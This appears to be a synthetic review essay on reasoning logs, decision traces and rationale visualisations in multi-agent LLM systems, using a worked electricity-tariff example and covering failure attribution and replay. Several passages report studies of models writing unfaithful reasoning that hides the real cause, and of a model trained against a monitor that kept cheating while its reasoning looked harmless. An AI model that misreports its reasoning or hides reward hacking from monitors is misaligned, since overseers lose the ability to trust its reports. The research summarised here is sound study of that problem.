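# Reasoning logs, decision traces and rationale visualisations in multi-agent LLM systems: what they reveal and whether they earn users' trust

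## How several agents produce one answer, and three ways of showing it

A large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that reads text and writes text in reply. An LLM agent is an LLM that works towards a goal in steps. It calls a tool, such as a web search or a calculator, reads the result and uses it to choose the next step. A multi-agent system consists of several LLM agents with separate roles that exchange messages to produce one output. The orchestrator, which may itself be an agent or an ordinary program, divides the task, assigns the parts and assembles the answer.

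Companies that offer these systems increasingly show users more than the answer. They may show the agents' written reasons, a record of which agent did what, or a diagram of the whole process. The hope is that seeing how an answer was produced will let people know when to believe it.

### From several agents to one reply

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, an engineering post from 2025, describes a typical design. A lead agent reads the user's question, makes a plan and creates subagents, which search the web in parallel. Each subagent has its own context window (the text a model can take into account at one time) and condenses its findings before reporting back. The lead agent compiles the reports into one text, and a separate citation agent matches the claims to sources. On the company's internal research test, this system outperformed a single agent by 90.2%. Anthropic's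 multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) as an ordinary chat, and most of that text never reaches the user.

Developers can also connect agents through handoffs or a manager agent, both described in OpenAI's programming guide *Orchestration and handoffs*. In a handoff, a specialist agent takes over the conversation and answers the user directly. A manager agent instead calls specialists as if they were tools and "keeps ownership of the reply". In *From Conversation to Orchestration*, Schömbs, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call the manager arrangement hierarchical and note that it is becoming more popular. The user doesn't have to deal with several agents at once, but everything the user learns passes through one of them. Schömbs and colleagues ask what happens when a subagent fails and the agent above it hides or ignores the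 failure.

The final answer reveals little about which agents shaped it. Jang and Sundar (2026) point out in *Less Interaction But More Explanation* that users may not know whether an outcome reflects the lead agent's decision, a subagent's or the influence of an outside tool, and may underestimate how much the agents disagreed along the way. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats attribution as an unsolved research problem, partly because each agent's contribution depends on the order of the work. Ordinary text also doesn't identify which agent wrote it. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) proposes planting a hidden statistical signal in each agent's choice of words, so that an auditor with the key can later identify which agent wrote each passage.

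### A run that goes wrong

Suppose a household uses 3,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity a year at 30 cents per kWh, which comes to 900 euros a year. A supplier offers a new tariff of 24 cents per kWh plus a standing charge of 20 euros a month. The household asks a multi-agent system whether to switch.

| Step | Agent | Work done | Passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orchestrator | Takes 3,000 kWh and 30 cents from last year's bill; assumes that consumption will stay the same | Request for the terms of the new tariff |
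| 2 | Research agent | Opens the supplier's price sheet: 24 cents per kWh, standing charge 20 euros a month | "24 cents per kWh, standing charge 20 euros" |
| 3 | Calculating agent | 3,000 × 0.24 + 20 = 740 euros, against 900 euros now | New tariff cheaper by 160 euros |
| 4 | Reviewing agent | Repeats the arithmetic | Calculation correct |
| 5 | Orchestrator | Writes the reply | Advice to switch and save 160 euros a year |

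The standing charge is actually 240 euros a year, so the new tariff would cost the household 960 euros, 60 more than it pays now. The mistake was leaving out the words "a month" at step 2.

The assumption about consumption at step 1 also matters. Each kWh is 6 cents cheaper under the new tariff, so the savings cover a standing charge of 240 euros a year only if the household uses more than 4,000 kWh a year. A household about to buy an electric car might well use more than that, and then switching would be right after all. Misreading the charge as 20 euros a year lowers the threshold to about 333 kWh. Almost any household uses more than that, so the misreading makes the assumption look harmless.

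From step 3 onwards, each agent does its job properly on what it has received. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) studies cases where every step looks right but the combined result is wrong, and gives a condition for when this is unavoidable. A rule that always picks a right action exists if and only if, for every possible observation, all the states that could have produced it share at least one right action. The message "standing charge 20 euros" could refer to a yearly charge, in which case the household should switch, or a monthly one, in which case it should stay. If those are the only choices, no action is right in both states. With k indistinguishable states, no two of which share a right action, the best any random choice can guarantee is a 1/k probability of success, which is one half here.

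Heng also tested the idea on a leading model, using 40 tasks that depended on the last event in a history of changes to a shared setting. The model solved all 40 when it could see that event. When Heng hid it, the model solved between 12 and 17, about as many as it would by guessing among three possibilities. Longer reasoning, voting and division into roles made no significant difference, but adding one sentence that stated the missing fact brought the score back to 40.

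The reviewing agent should still have reopened the price sheet, which would have been right in both worlds. The theorem covers only agents that exchange messages without gathering new evidence. A well-informed model might also reasonably suspect that standing charges are usually due monthly, but it couldn't confirm this by re-reading the message.

Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured this kind of loss by passing claims through chains of five agents, each of which wrote a short summary for the next. No human users took part. When one model filled all five places, 74.7% of the claims still had their original meaning after the first agent and 62.7% after the fifth. In a chain of five different models, the share fell from 93.5% to 31.3%. When the agents also passed on a structured record of each claim's source, evidence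 and history, 97.0% of claims in the single-model chains kept their meaning to the end. These were small open models, with about 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the claims were ones that Wikipedia could neither support nor refute, so the rates are a poor guide to how often a current commercial system would lose "a month". Still, the results suggest that such losses are ordinary and that the form of the message can influence them.

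A reader cannot tell from a wrong answer which kind of mistake produced it. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined 3,211 failed debates among agents and found that in 94.9% of them the agents failed to recover from an earlier mistake. But of the 500 debates they examined that ended correctly, 91.2% also contained at least one error, so a reader who finds an error in the record of a run cannot conclude that the answer is wrong.

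### Reasons, events and pictures

Three kinds of display promise to open up a run like the one about the tariff.

A reasoning log is the text in which an agent states its reasoning. An interface may show the raw log, a summary, or a version the agent writes after answering. The calculating agent's log might read, "Energy comes to 720 euros, the standing charge adds 20, and the total is 740." This is clear and honest but gives no sign of a problem. The research agent's log might mention the monthly charge, or omit it because the agent saw no difficulty there.

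A decision trace is a time-ordered, linked record of what happened in a run: the messages, tool calls, inputs and outputs, with the agent responsible for each. Its raw material includes the agent's actions, the tools it called and what they returned, timestamps, call identifiers and intermediate states (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, 2026). The software around the agents usually writes this record, so it doesn't depend on an agent's account of its own thinking. A reader can find the words missing from the research agent's message only if the trace of the tariff run also keeps the text of the price sheet. Comparing the two is easy in a run of five steps but harder in longer runs because, as *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) notes, agents may paraphrase, summarise and reuse a piece of evidence several times before it supports a claim.

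A rationale visualisation is a diagram, timeline, card or icon that designers build from a log or trace to make it easier to read and to show how the parts fit together. *XAGEN* (Wang, Koh and colleagues, 2025), for example, turns raw logs into a flowchart in which boxes for agents, tasks and tools light up in the order of the run. For the tariff, this might be four boxes joined by arrows, with a green tick on the reviewing agent. The picture would be accurate, since the agent did approve the calculation, but a reader could easily think the tick meant the price had been approved too. A visualisation contains no evidence beyond what is in the log or trace, and it usually leaves out much of that.

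In practice, many systems store the agents' stated reasons in the same file as their actions, and engineers often call a reasoning log a "reasoning trace". It is still useful to distinguish the stated reasons from the events. For example, the research agent may write that it passed on the full terms of the tariff, but only the message it sent can show whether it did.

### Developers, auditors and non-expert users

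People use these displays for different purposes. *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (Naik, Passi and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 13 practitioners who build and use multi-agent systems at a large technology company. It groups their ideas of transparency by audience: developers, users, and those responsible for governance.

Developers want to find and repair faults. One developer interviewed wanted to be able to ask, at any point in a run, what information an agent was basing its decision on. In the tariff case, asking this about the calculating agent would lead to the shortened message, and the repair might be a rule that every price must be passed on with its unit and period. Anthropic's engineers had a similar need when users complained that agents were missing obvious information. The cause might have been poor search queries, poor sources or a broken tool, and the engineers could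 diagnose such failures only after they added full tracing. Developers can therefore accept a long, ugly record as long as it is complete.

An auditor must work out afterwards who or what was responsible, and whether the system followed the rules that applied to it. *Auditable Agents* (2026) argues that no agent system can be accountable unless outsiders can audit it, and finds that current records often omit or barely record retries, approvals and handoffs between agents. An auditor of a tariff-comparison service would most want to see the handoff at step 2. They would also ask who had limited the reviewing agent to arithmetic, and how many other households received the same advice.

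A non-expert user uses the output of such systems but does not build them, and often cannot check the answer unaided. The household wants to know whether to switch, and has perhaps two minutes. Vineis and colleagues consider execution traces too long and complex for most such readers and note that existing tools mainly serve debugging and monitoring. In a position paper without a user test, Jang and Sundar suggest that users might instead need an account of the steps taken, a statement of what remains uncertain, and an explanation of how the agents coordinated. For the household, the statement of uncertainty would include the assumption about consumption, and the explanation of coordination would show that the reviewing agent had checked the sums but not the price.

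A display that suits one of these readers may not suit another. Naik and colleagues warn that the detail developers need may overwhelm users, while a summary made for users may leave out what an auditor requires. Engineers' praise for a trace viewer is therefore weak evidence that a household could use it. *Transparency in Agentic AI*, by Raza, Radwan and colleagues, adds regulators and third parties to the list of readers.

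### The argument for showing the work

The case for giving these displays to non-expert users has an intuitive appeal. One of the practitioners in the interviews by Naik and colleagues called transparency "paramount to creating trust", because people have to see what the system is doing. The same person expected that a user's first demand would be "prove it", and a view of the work is not yet a proof that the result is right. To get from the one to the other, the argument needs five premises:

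1. The record contains what matters to the answer.
2. The record is faithful: the reasons it gives reflect what actually determined the output.
3. Users can understand the record, or the picture that designers make of it.
4. Understanding it helps users tell right answers from wrong ones.
5. Users' reliance follows: they accept the answers they have reason to think right, and check or reject the others.

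If all five hold, showing the work should lead to calibrated trust, which is high when the system is right and low when it is wrong. The danger is overreliance, where a user accepts an output they should have rejected or checked. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire, while reliance is what the user does. For example, a household may report doubts about the advice and still sign the new contract. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (Raza, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes trust from trustworthiness, which is whether a system behaves safely, fairly and predictably enough to deserve trust. A display could increase users' trust without making the system more trustworthy.

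Each premise can fail while the ones before it hold. The trace may keep the price sheet, but the household may not open it. The household may read every step, follow the arithmetic and become more confident in a figure that is 220 euros too low. It may also notice the missing "a month" but switch anyway because the reviewing agent approved the result. Faithfulness needs its own tests because, as *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) cautions, a fluent rationale need not reflect the computations that produced the output. Experiments can test all five premises, since each is a claim about how systems or people behave.

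## Reasoning logs: what agents say about their own reasoning

Raw logs, summaries and justifications written after the answer can look identical because all are fluent prose about steps and reasons. But they relate to the answer in very different ways, so a reader needs to know which kind they are reading.

### Three ways to produce a log

An LLM writes one token at a time, and each new token is based on all the text so far, including the model's own. If the model writes out some working before it answers, that working becomes part of the input for the answer. Researchers call this working a chain of thought. Users of earlier models got it by adding an instruction such as "think step by step" to the question. Developers now train reasoning models, which write out their working at length without such an instruction. A raw log is the unedited text of this working.

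A second model writes the summary, shortening the raw text for display and leaving out whatever it treats as minor. Suppose the calculating agent in the tariff run had written, "The message gives no period for the standing charge, so I will take it as yearly." This would be the most useful sentence in the run for the household, but a summariser focused on the main calculation could easily omit it.

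To get a justification after the fact, a developer gives a model the question and the finished answer and asks for reasons. The answer cannot depend on these reasons, because it came first. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Lindsey and colleagues looked inside one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, while it added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary calculation with a kind of lookup table for sums such as "something near 36 plus something near 60". When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one, which does give 95, but left out the lookup.

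One model can write the justification for another model's answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) used all three kinds of log in an experiment where high-school graduates judged DeepSeek R1's answers to difficult exam problems. R1 produced the raw logs, GPT-4o-mini condensed them into summaries, and DeepSeek V3 wrote arguments that R1's answers were correct. Half the answers each participant saw were wrong, and DeepSeek V3 argued that those were correct too.

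### What the leading products show

Developers who build on Claude cannot obtain the raw chain of thought, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the documentation for models up to Claude Fable 5.2. They can obtain a summary, but a different model writes it and the answering model never sees it. On the newer models, the summary is off by default. Anthropic says it withholds the raw text to prevent misuse, and on several models the service may refuse a request to write out the internal reasoning in the reply. A trial option returns only the short progress notes that some models write between tool calls.

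OpenAI has a similar policy. Its guide to reasoning models says developers can see how many tokens the reasoning used but not the tokens themselves. Summaries are available on request, according to OpenAI documentation quoted in a reply to *Why Does Reasoning Summaries Do This?*, a thread on the company's developer forum. Google's *Gemini thinking* says developers can likewise switch on summaries of the model's "raw thoughts".

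Raw logs remain available from open-weight models such as DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to return gpt-oss's reasoning and notes that the company's hosted models do not offer this "for the time being".

These rules cover the interfaces that other companies build their products on. A household using a tariff adviser built on a leading closed model will therefore see a summary at best, and only if the adviser's developer requested one. According to Palod and colleagues, the logs that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show to their own users are also summaries. A multi-agent system could also show a raw log from an open-weight research agent next to a summary from a closed orchestrator, with nothing on the screen to distinguish them.

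### Faithful, plausible and correct

Barez and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the factors that were causally important to the model's decision and correctly describes how they worked together. It may still leave out detail. They set four conditions. Each step must be relevant, so that replacing it with its opposite would change the answer. The answer must depend on the stated reasoning and not on some other cause. The explanation must be complete, with no critical factor missing. The reasoning must also be sound, meaning that it follows the standards of the field, such as logic or law.

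The last condition, soundness, fits awkwardly with the others because a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately, as Barez and colleagues acknowledge. It is clearer to treat soundness as part of correctness, which is whether the steps and the answer are right. Plausibility, by contrast, is how convincing an explanation seems to the reader.

The calculating agent's log in the tariff run illustrates the difference:

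> The new tariff costs 24 cents per kWh. For 3,000 kWh that is 720 euros. The standing charge is 20 euros, so the yearly total is 740 euros. The household now pays 900 euros. Switching saves 160 euros a year.

Suppose this log is completely faithful. The agent multiplied, added and compared just as it wrote, and if the charge in its input had been 240 euros, its total would have been 960. The log is also plausible, since anyone can check the arithmetic on each line. Yet the total is wrong because the words "a month" had disappeared before the agent began, so even a faithful log of its reasoning could not include them.

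A reader can therefore reach a wrong answer by following a faithful log. An answer can also be right when its log is unfaithful, as with 36 plus 59. Tests of faithfulness check only whether the log misreports the reasoning, so they cannot detect whether the reasoning started from a bad input.

### Planting a hint

Researchers can test a log by introducing a cause themselves and checking whether the log mentions it. They use this indirect method because they have no readable record of the model's real reasons to compare the log with. They ask a question without a hint, then ask it again with a hint in the prompt that favours a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch. The share of these switches in which the log mentions the hint is a measure of faithfulness.

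Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of this experiment in 2023 with single models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. They reordered the multiple-choice options in the prompt's examples so that the right answer always had the same letter. The models often chose that letter for the new question even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the logs contained detailed arguments for the wrong answers but no mention of the pattern.

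Those models predate today's reasoning models, whose results are better but far from perfect. When Chen and colleagues (2025) put an explicit answer in the prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Using different hints, Chua and Evans (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned them 59% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 only 7%. DeepSeek-V3 had no comparable training in reasoning, which suggests that such training makes logs more faithful. But the two studies got different rates for DeepSeek-R1, so the rate also depends on the test.

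In one case, researchers could see what a model was doing while it wrote a misleading log. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The log looked like an ordinary derivation ending in 4, but the researchers found that the model had worked backwards, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because it would lead to 4. A reader checking whether the steps led to the answer would not have noticed the problem, because the model had chosen the steps to lead there.

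Zaman and Srivastava, whom Barez and colleagues cite, caution that the hint test can overstate unfaithfulness. It can also understate it, because a model that always mentions hints may still leave out other causes that no experimenter planted. The published rates are for models from early 2025, and the rates for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra could be quite different. Outsiders would now have trouble measuring them, because if they planted a hint and saw only a summary that omitted it, they could not tell whether the answering model or the summariser had left it out.

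### Cutting and altering the steps

Another test is to delete or rewrite a step in the log, let the model continue from the edited text and check whether the answer changes. If it does not, the answer probably did not depend much on that step. Lanham and colleagues deleted "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's working for the square root of 144, and the model still answered 12.

Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports a 2025 experiment that tested open reasoning models one at a time on mathematics questions. Between 30% and 60% of the reasoning steps had "minimal causal impact" on the answers, and removing half of the steps barely affected performance. The written reasoning still contributed to the answers, since the other 40% to 70% of steps had more than a minimal effect.

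An unchanged answer is also ambiguous. A model may have several ways to reach the same result and use another when the experimenter blocks one, so the deleted step could still have mattered in the original run. If the answer changes, the reason may simply be that the edited log is so unlike anything the model would write that the model behaves erratically. Barez and colleagues regard separating these explanations as an open problem.

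Some unfaithfulness is visible without any experiment. A model may miscalculate a triangle's hypotenuse as 16 instead of 13, then a few lines later add up the perimeter using "the hypotenuse length of 13" without mentioning the error. The final answer is right even though the written steps would give a wrong one, so the model must have corrected itself in a computation that the log omits. A careful reader could notice this in a raw log, but a summary would probably give only the corrected number.

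### Whether the words carry the meaning readers find in them

Some researchers doubt that the text of a raw log is necessarily meaningful. Palod and colleagues cite experiments in which models reached correct answers even though their intermediate text made no sense to human readers. In work that Barez and colleagues review, models trained on random or corrupted reasoning performed about as well as models trained on correct reasoning. Other models improved when researchers let them produce a row of dots before answering. The dots contain no information about the problem, so the benefit must come from the additional computation. On this view, some of the text that looks like reasoning may only give the model more computation before it answers.

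The opposing view is that the log is part of the computation when a task is hard enough. A model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token. A problem with many dependent steps may need more than that, in which case the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Emmons and colleagues (2025) argue that a model planning something complicated therefore has difficulty keeping the plan out of its log. Baker and colleagues (2025) found that logs did reveal when a model was collecting reward in training without doing the work. Even an incomplete log can help a monitor detect this if the model writes down its intention some of the time.

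The two positions are compatible if logs are more informative for some tasks than for others, and the evidence supports that reading better than either extreme. Experiments with corrupted training text show that meaningful steps are not always necessary, but they don't show that a model solving a long problem doesn't use the numbers it has written down. Logs may therefore be less informative for non-expert users, because many of their questions are easy for a current model. A model could probably work out 3,000 × 0.24 + 20 without writing anything, so a log of that calculation may only present a result it already had.

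Training can also make a log less informative. When Baker and colleagues rewarded a model for reasoning that looked harmless to a monitor, the model learned to write harmless-looking text while continuing to cheat. A company that trained its models to produce logs users like might accidentally cause a similar problem.

Barez and colleagues defend the demand for faithful explanations against the objection that people also invent reasons for what they have done. They reply that in important matters we can check people's accounts against documents and other evidence, and that developers can inspect a model's internal workings in a way nobody may inspect a person's. Another objection is that an unfaithful explanation can still be useful. A model might reach a diagnosis by recognising a similar case and then justify it from the textbook, and a doctor could check the textbook argument on its merits.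 This is a good reason to show explanations to doctors, but a weaker reason to show them to readers who cannot check the argument and take the log as evidence that the system reasoned well.

Some specialists also take logs at face value. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought. In 21.7% of them, the main method or a safety argument relied on the log as an account of the model's actual reasoning. In medical AI, 14 of 35 papers did so.

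### Messages and private reasoning

Everything so far concerns a single model's reports about itself. Multi-agent systems also produce messages between agents, which readers have reason to treat differently.

Suppose the research agent reasons privately, producing a text r, and then sends a message m to the calculating agent, which also has an instruction q from the orchestrator. The calculating agent's output y is then a function of q, m and some randomness:

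y = f(q, m, randomness)

The private text r is not an input to the function, so it can affect the calculating agent's output y only by changing the message m. In the tariff run, the same message would have led to a result of 740 euros whether or not the research agent had privately noted that the charge was monthly.

A message is therefore much better evidence of what the next agent had to work with than any agent's account of its thinking. It is especially useful for showing what the next agent was not told. If a fact is in neither the message nor the instruction, that agent did not get it from the other agents. Finding a fact there is weaker evidence that the agent used it, because the agent may have overlooked it. A message can also be a real input and still be wrong or incomplete, as the research agent's was.

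Agents also make claims about themselves in messages. If the research agent had told the reviewing agent, "I have checked the price against the supplier's sheet," that message would have been a real input to the review and might explain why the reviewer looked no further. But it would be no better evidence that the check took place than any other self-report. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, recommend linking each stated intention to the action that followed and to what the tool returned, and showing the user any discrepancy.

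How developers connect the agents determines which text is private and which is shared. They may give all agents a common memory or pass on the whole conversation. OpenAI also lets a model reuse encrypted reasoning from earlier turns, including reasoning by other models in the same family. If a developer uses this feature when one agent takes over from another, the second agent's input includes the first agent's reasoning as well as the visible messages, and neither the user nor the developer can read that reasoning.

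### Stated reasons at the poker table

Few experiments have compared agents' stated reasoning with their actions while other agents are present. *TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did so with six LLM agents that played Texas Hold'em poker against each other and against five simple programs with fixed strategies. The agents were rivals rather than parts of a system producing one joint output, and no human users took part. Poker is useful for this comparison because a computer can calculate much of what a sensible player should consider, such as the chance of winning the hand and the price of staying in relative to the money at stake.

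Before each move, an agent wrote a short rationale and filled in a structured record of its action and reasons. Two auditors, a set of fixed rules and an LLM, then assessed whether the reasons fitted the action and the state of the game. They classed an explanation as "rationalised" if it contradicted the facts, was implausible or left out beliefs that mattered to the decision. In Texas Hold'em, players first bet on their own two cards, and shared cards then appear on the table in three stages.

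| Stage of the hand | Decisions | Rationalised, according to the LLM auditor | Rationalised, according to the fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shared cards | 1,533 | 31% | 15% |
| Three shared cards | 411 | 61% | 27% |
| Four shared cards | 291 | 64% | 33% |
| Five shared cards | 192 | 65% | 39% |

By the LLM auditor's count, the rate roughly doubles once there are shared cards to consider, then hardly changes. Wang and colleagues conclude that self-reports become less faithful as decisions become more complex. This seems to conflict with the idea that logs are most informative on hard tasks, but unlike the hint and deletion tests, this experiment had auditors check whether a stated reason made sense given the cards and the move. An agent could therefore count as rationalising when it truthfully gave a bad reason for a bad move, or pass with a sensible reason it had invented.

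This appears to have affected the results. The fixed rules flagged all 278 high-risk moves and 11% of the rest, which suggests that the flags depended on the move as much as on the explanation. The LLM auditors also agreed less with the rules in the later stages. The table is therefore good evidence that agents' stated reasons often don't fit the situation, but weaker evidence about what caused their moves.

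There is clearer evidence that the agents' beliefs about their opponents influenced their actions. After each hand, every agent rated its opponents from 0 to 1 on five traits, including aggressiveness and risk tolerance, and these ratings became part of its input for later decisions. Wang and colleagues shifted one rating at a time by 2.5 in log-odds, up or down, and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. An upward shift turned a rating of 0.5 into about 0.92. Changing the aggressiveness rating altered the agent's action in 26% of cases, and changing the risk tolerance rating did so in 27%. The actions shifted in the expected direction nearly 90% of the time, and the variation between repeated runs with unchanged ratings could not explain these shifts.

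So the written beliefs influenced the agents' play, as one would expect, since the agents received them as input. But this did not make the beliefs accurate. The agents soon ranked the fixed-strategy players correctly by aggressiveness, which is easy to see from a player's bets, but the models disagreed about who was willing to take risks.

### An assistant that mistook a toy for a truck

In *Thoughts without Thinking*, Manuvinakurike, Moss and colleagues (2025) ran a smaller test of cooperating agents. Their system is meant to guide factory technicians, and they tested it on toy vehicle assembly. One agent plans the work, others retrieve passages from the manual and compose an answer, and a safety agent makes the final check. The questions were about either the toys or the assistant itself, and technicians helped write those about the assistant. Three of the researchers scored a sample of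 answers and logs, and GPT-4o scored the full set of 2,529. The researchers concluded that the logs do not help end users, but this is their own assessment, as no technicians judged the logs.

Versions of the system with reasoning models gave worse answers than versions with ordinary models. That comparison is weak evidence about logs, because the two groups of models also differed in training, and all were small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The weak correlation between log scores and answer scores is more relevant. Many logs received the middle score, for partly correct or confusing content, whether the answer was right or wrong. Someone who judged an answer by the quality of its log would often have been misled. The scores are rough, since GPT-4o and the human reviewers agreed only moderately on questions about the assistant and less on questions about the toys.

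In one case the assistant reported that it could communicate only in English because, according to its log, the context listed no other language. When the researchers wrote to it in German, it replied sensibly. The log showed how the assistant had reached a false conclusion about its own abilities, but a user who read the log would have found that conclusion more convincing.

Another question was what the toy's dump box is connected to. The log begins with the toy and the assembly guide, moves on to what a dump box "typically" is, and soon covers clutch plates, solenoids and gear changes. The answer describes the transmission of a real vehicle. A reader who knows the toy can see where the reasoning goes wrong, but not why. Manuvinakurike and colleagues suggest that the answering agent may have had the right passage of the manual but followed more familiar associations from its training, or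 that the retrieval agent may have overfilled the context window, so that the answering agent fell back on general knowledge. The log is consistent with both explanations. Deciding between them would require looking at the text that the retrieval agent passed on.

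## Decision traces: what happened and which step caused the failure

A good decision trace would contain the text that the toy assistant's retrieval agent passed on. But even a complete trace shows what happened much more clearly than why the answer was wrong.

### How software records a run

Most tracing tools store a run as spans. A span records one operation, such as a call to an agent or a tool. It has an identifier, a start and end time, the details of the operation, and the identifier of its parent, the larger operation it belongs to. A viewer can use these parent identifiers to arrange the spans as a tree.

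OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, publishes common names for these records so that different tools can read the same trace. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers three kinds of operation in a run: invoking a workflow, invoking an agent and executing a tool. The document is still marked "Development", and the names keep changing. OpenTelemetry added the span for a whole workflow only in version 1.41, according to the database company Greptime (2026).

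With these names, a trace of the tariff run might look like this. Times are in seconds, and the table leaves out the language model calls inside each agent's span.

| Span | Parent | Operation | Agent | Time | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | invoke_workflow | none | 0–41 | "Should we switch?" and last year's bill | "Switch and save 160 euros a year" |
| B | A | invoke_agent | Orchestrator | 0–4 | The question and the bill | "Find the terms of the new tariff" |
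| C | A | invoke_agent | Research agent | 4–17 | "Find the terms of the new tariff" | "24 cents per kWh, standing charge 20 euros" |
| D | C | execute_tool | Research agent | 6–9 | Address of the price sheet | "24 cents per kWh, standing charge 20 euros a month" |
| E | A | invoke_agent | Calculating agent | 17–24 | Output of C; 3,000 kWh at 30 cents | "740 euros against 900, so 160 cheaper" |
| F | A | invoke_agent | Reviewing agent | 24–30 | Output of E | "Calculation correct" |
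| G | A | invoke_agent | Orchestrator | 30–41 | Outputs of E and F | "Switch and save 160 euros a year" |

The table includes the text of the outputs, so anyone who compares D and C can see the words "a month" disappear. Under the OpenTelemetry conventions, developers have to switch on the recording of prompts and responses, as the monitoring company OpenObserve explains. Without that text, the trace would show that the research agent opened a page and answered eight seconds later, but not what it read or wrote. Developers often have good reasons to leave the text out, since it may contain personal data and takes up a lot of storage.

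### From sequence to cause

In the table, the reviewing agent's approval comes just before the final reply and is part of the orchestrator's input, but the orchestrator might well have written the same reply without it. The order of the spans and their parents show which operations came first and which contained others, but not which ones affected the reply.

Researchers who study failure attribution, the task of finding the agent and step whose error made a run fail, therefore define the cause by what would have happened otherwise. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, write the usual definition out formally. Take a failed run with steps 1 to T. Replace the action at step t with a correct one, keep everything before t as it was, and let the system continue from there. If the new run succeeds, step t contains a decisive error. The root cause is the earliest such step:

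t* = min { t : correcting step t turns failure into success }

In the tariff run, the research agent's replacement message would be "24 cents per kWh, standing charge 20 euros a month". The calculating agent would then get 960 euros, and the orchestrator would advise the household to stay.

Establishing that this is the earliest decisive error also requires testing the step before it. Suppose the orchestrator had asked about future consumption instead of assuming it, and the household had answered 3,000 kWh. The later agents would still have dropped the words "a month", and the advice would still have been wrong. But the orchestrator could also have asked for "the total yearly cost, with the period of every charge", which might have prevented the failure. Whether step 1 counts as decisive then depends on whether "correcting" a step includes improving an instruction that contained no mistake,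 which the definition leaves unclear.

### Replaying the run

The definition suggests an experiment, which researchers call counterfactual replay. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, ran it on single agents in a simulated back office of an online shop, without human users. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Restore the shop's data and the agent's context to the moment before the suspect action, and check that every recorded result comes out identical.
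2. Carry out a different action in its place.
3. Let the same agent continue alone to the end, five times.
4. Do the same with the original action, again five times, as a placebo.

The score is the difference between the two success rates:

causal repair = (successes after the new action ÷ 5) − (successes after the original action ÷ 5)

The placebo is necessary because a language model can respond differently to the same input. When Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs at a random step and changed nothing, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. If someone had changed an irrelevant step in those runs, that change could have seemed to cause the recovery. In the tariff run, the calculating agent might occasionally guess that a standing charge of 20 euros is monthly. If that happened in one of five placebo runs, and all five runs with the full message gave the right advice, the causal repair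 would be 5/5 − 1/5, or 80 percentage points.

Thirteen recent models then tried to diagnose 62 failures by reading the record of each run and proposing one replacement action. Grok 4.7 scored highest, at 51.3 points, but no difference between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. There were five failures that no model repaired.

One of these runs shows why it can be hard to blame a failure on a single step. An agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and after 44 steps the required email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Nine models rewrote the email at step 43, and four or all five of the continuations then succeeded, compared with one of five with the original email. Two others went back to step 34 and had the agent look up an order, and three of five continuations succeeded, compared with none from the original step. Under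 the rule that the earliest decisive error is the cause, step 34 caused the failure, but step 43 is the better place to fix the run. Another model changed a refund at step 42, and none of its continuations succeeded, compared with three of five with the original refund.

The tariff run has the same ambiguity. The calculating agent could have asked what period the charge covered, or the reviewing agent could have reopened the price sheet. Either would have saved the run, and the research agent is blamed only because the definition includes the word "earliest". *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule. If a later agent has the job of catching an error, the paper treats the run as recoverable until that agent misses the error, and places the failure at that step. The reviewing agent had only to check the arithmetic, so step 2 remains the cause. If its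 instructions had been to check the advice against the sources, it would be responsible, even if the run contained the same messages in the same order.

A run can also contain several errors, each enough to make it fail. Suppose the calculating agent had also misread the current price as 35 cents, putting the household's current bill at 1,050 euros a year. If only the standing charge were corrected, the new tariff would cost 960 euros and still look cheaper. If only the current price were corrected, the comparison would be 740 euros for the new tariff against 900 for the current one, and the advice would still be to switch. Neither correction alone makes the run succeed, so by the definition it has no decisive error, even though it contains two obvious mistakes.

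Replay also takes a lot of computation. Testing one correction at each of T steps, with k continuations and k placebo runs each time, takes about k × T × (T + 1) further steps if every continuation is as long as the original. With k = 5, that comes to 150 steps for the tariff run and about 22,000 for a failure of 66 steps, the average length in *ReplayRCA*. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026) describes a way to reduce this by predicting which events are worth replaying. On kinds of trace absent from its training data, the predictor's first five choices included 93% of the events that replay would have marked as important. *AgenTracer* uses replay to label a set of failed runs, then trains a small model on them to diagnose new runs by reading alone.

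Outside a simulation, it may be impossible to restore the earlier state. The supplier may have changed its price sheet, or an agent may have sent an email that can't be withdrawn.

### How often software finds the failing step
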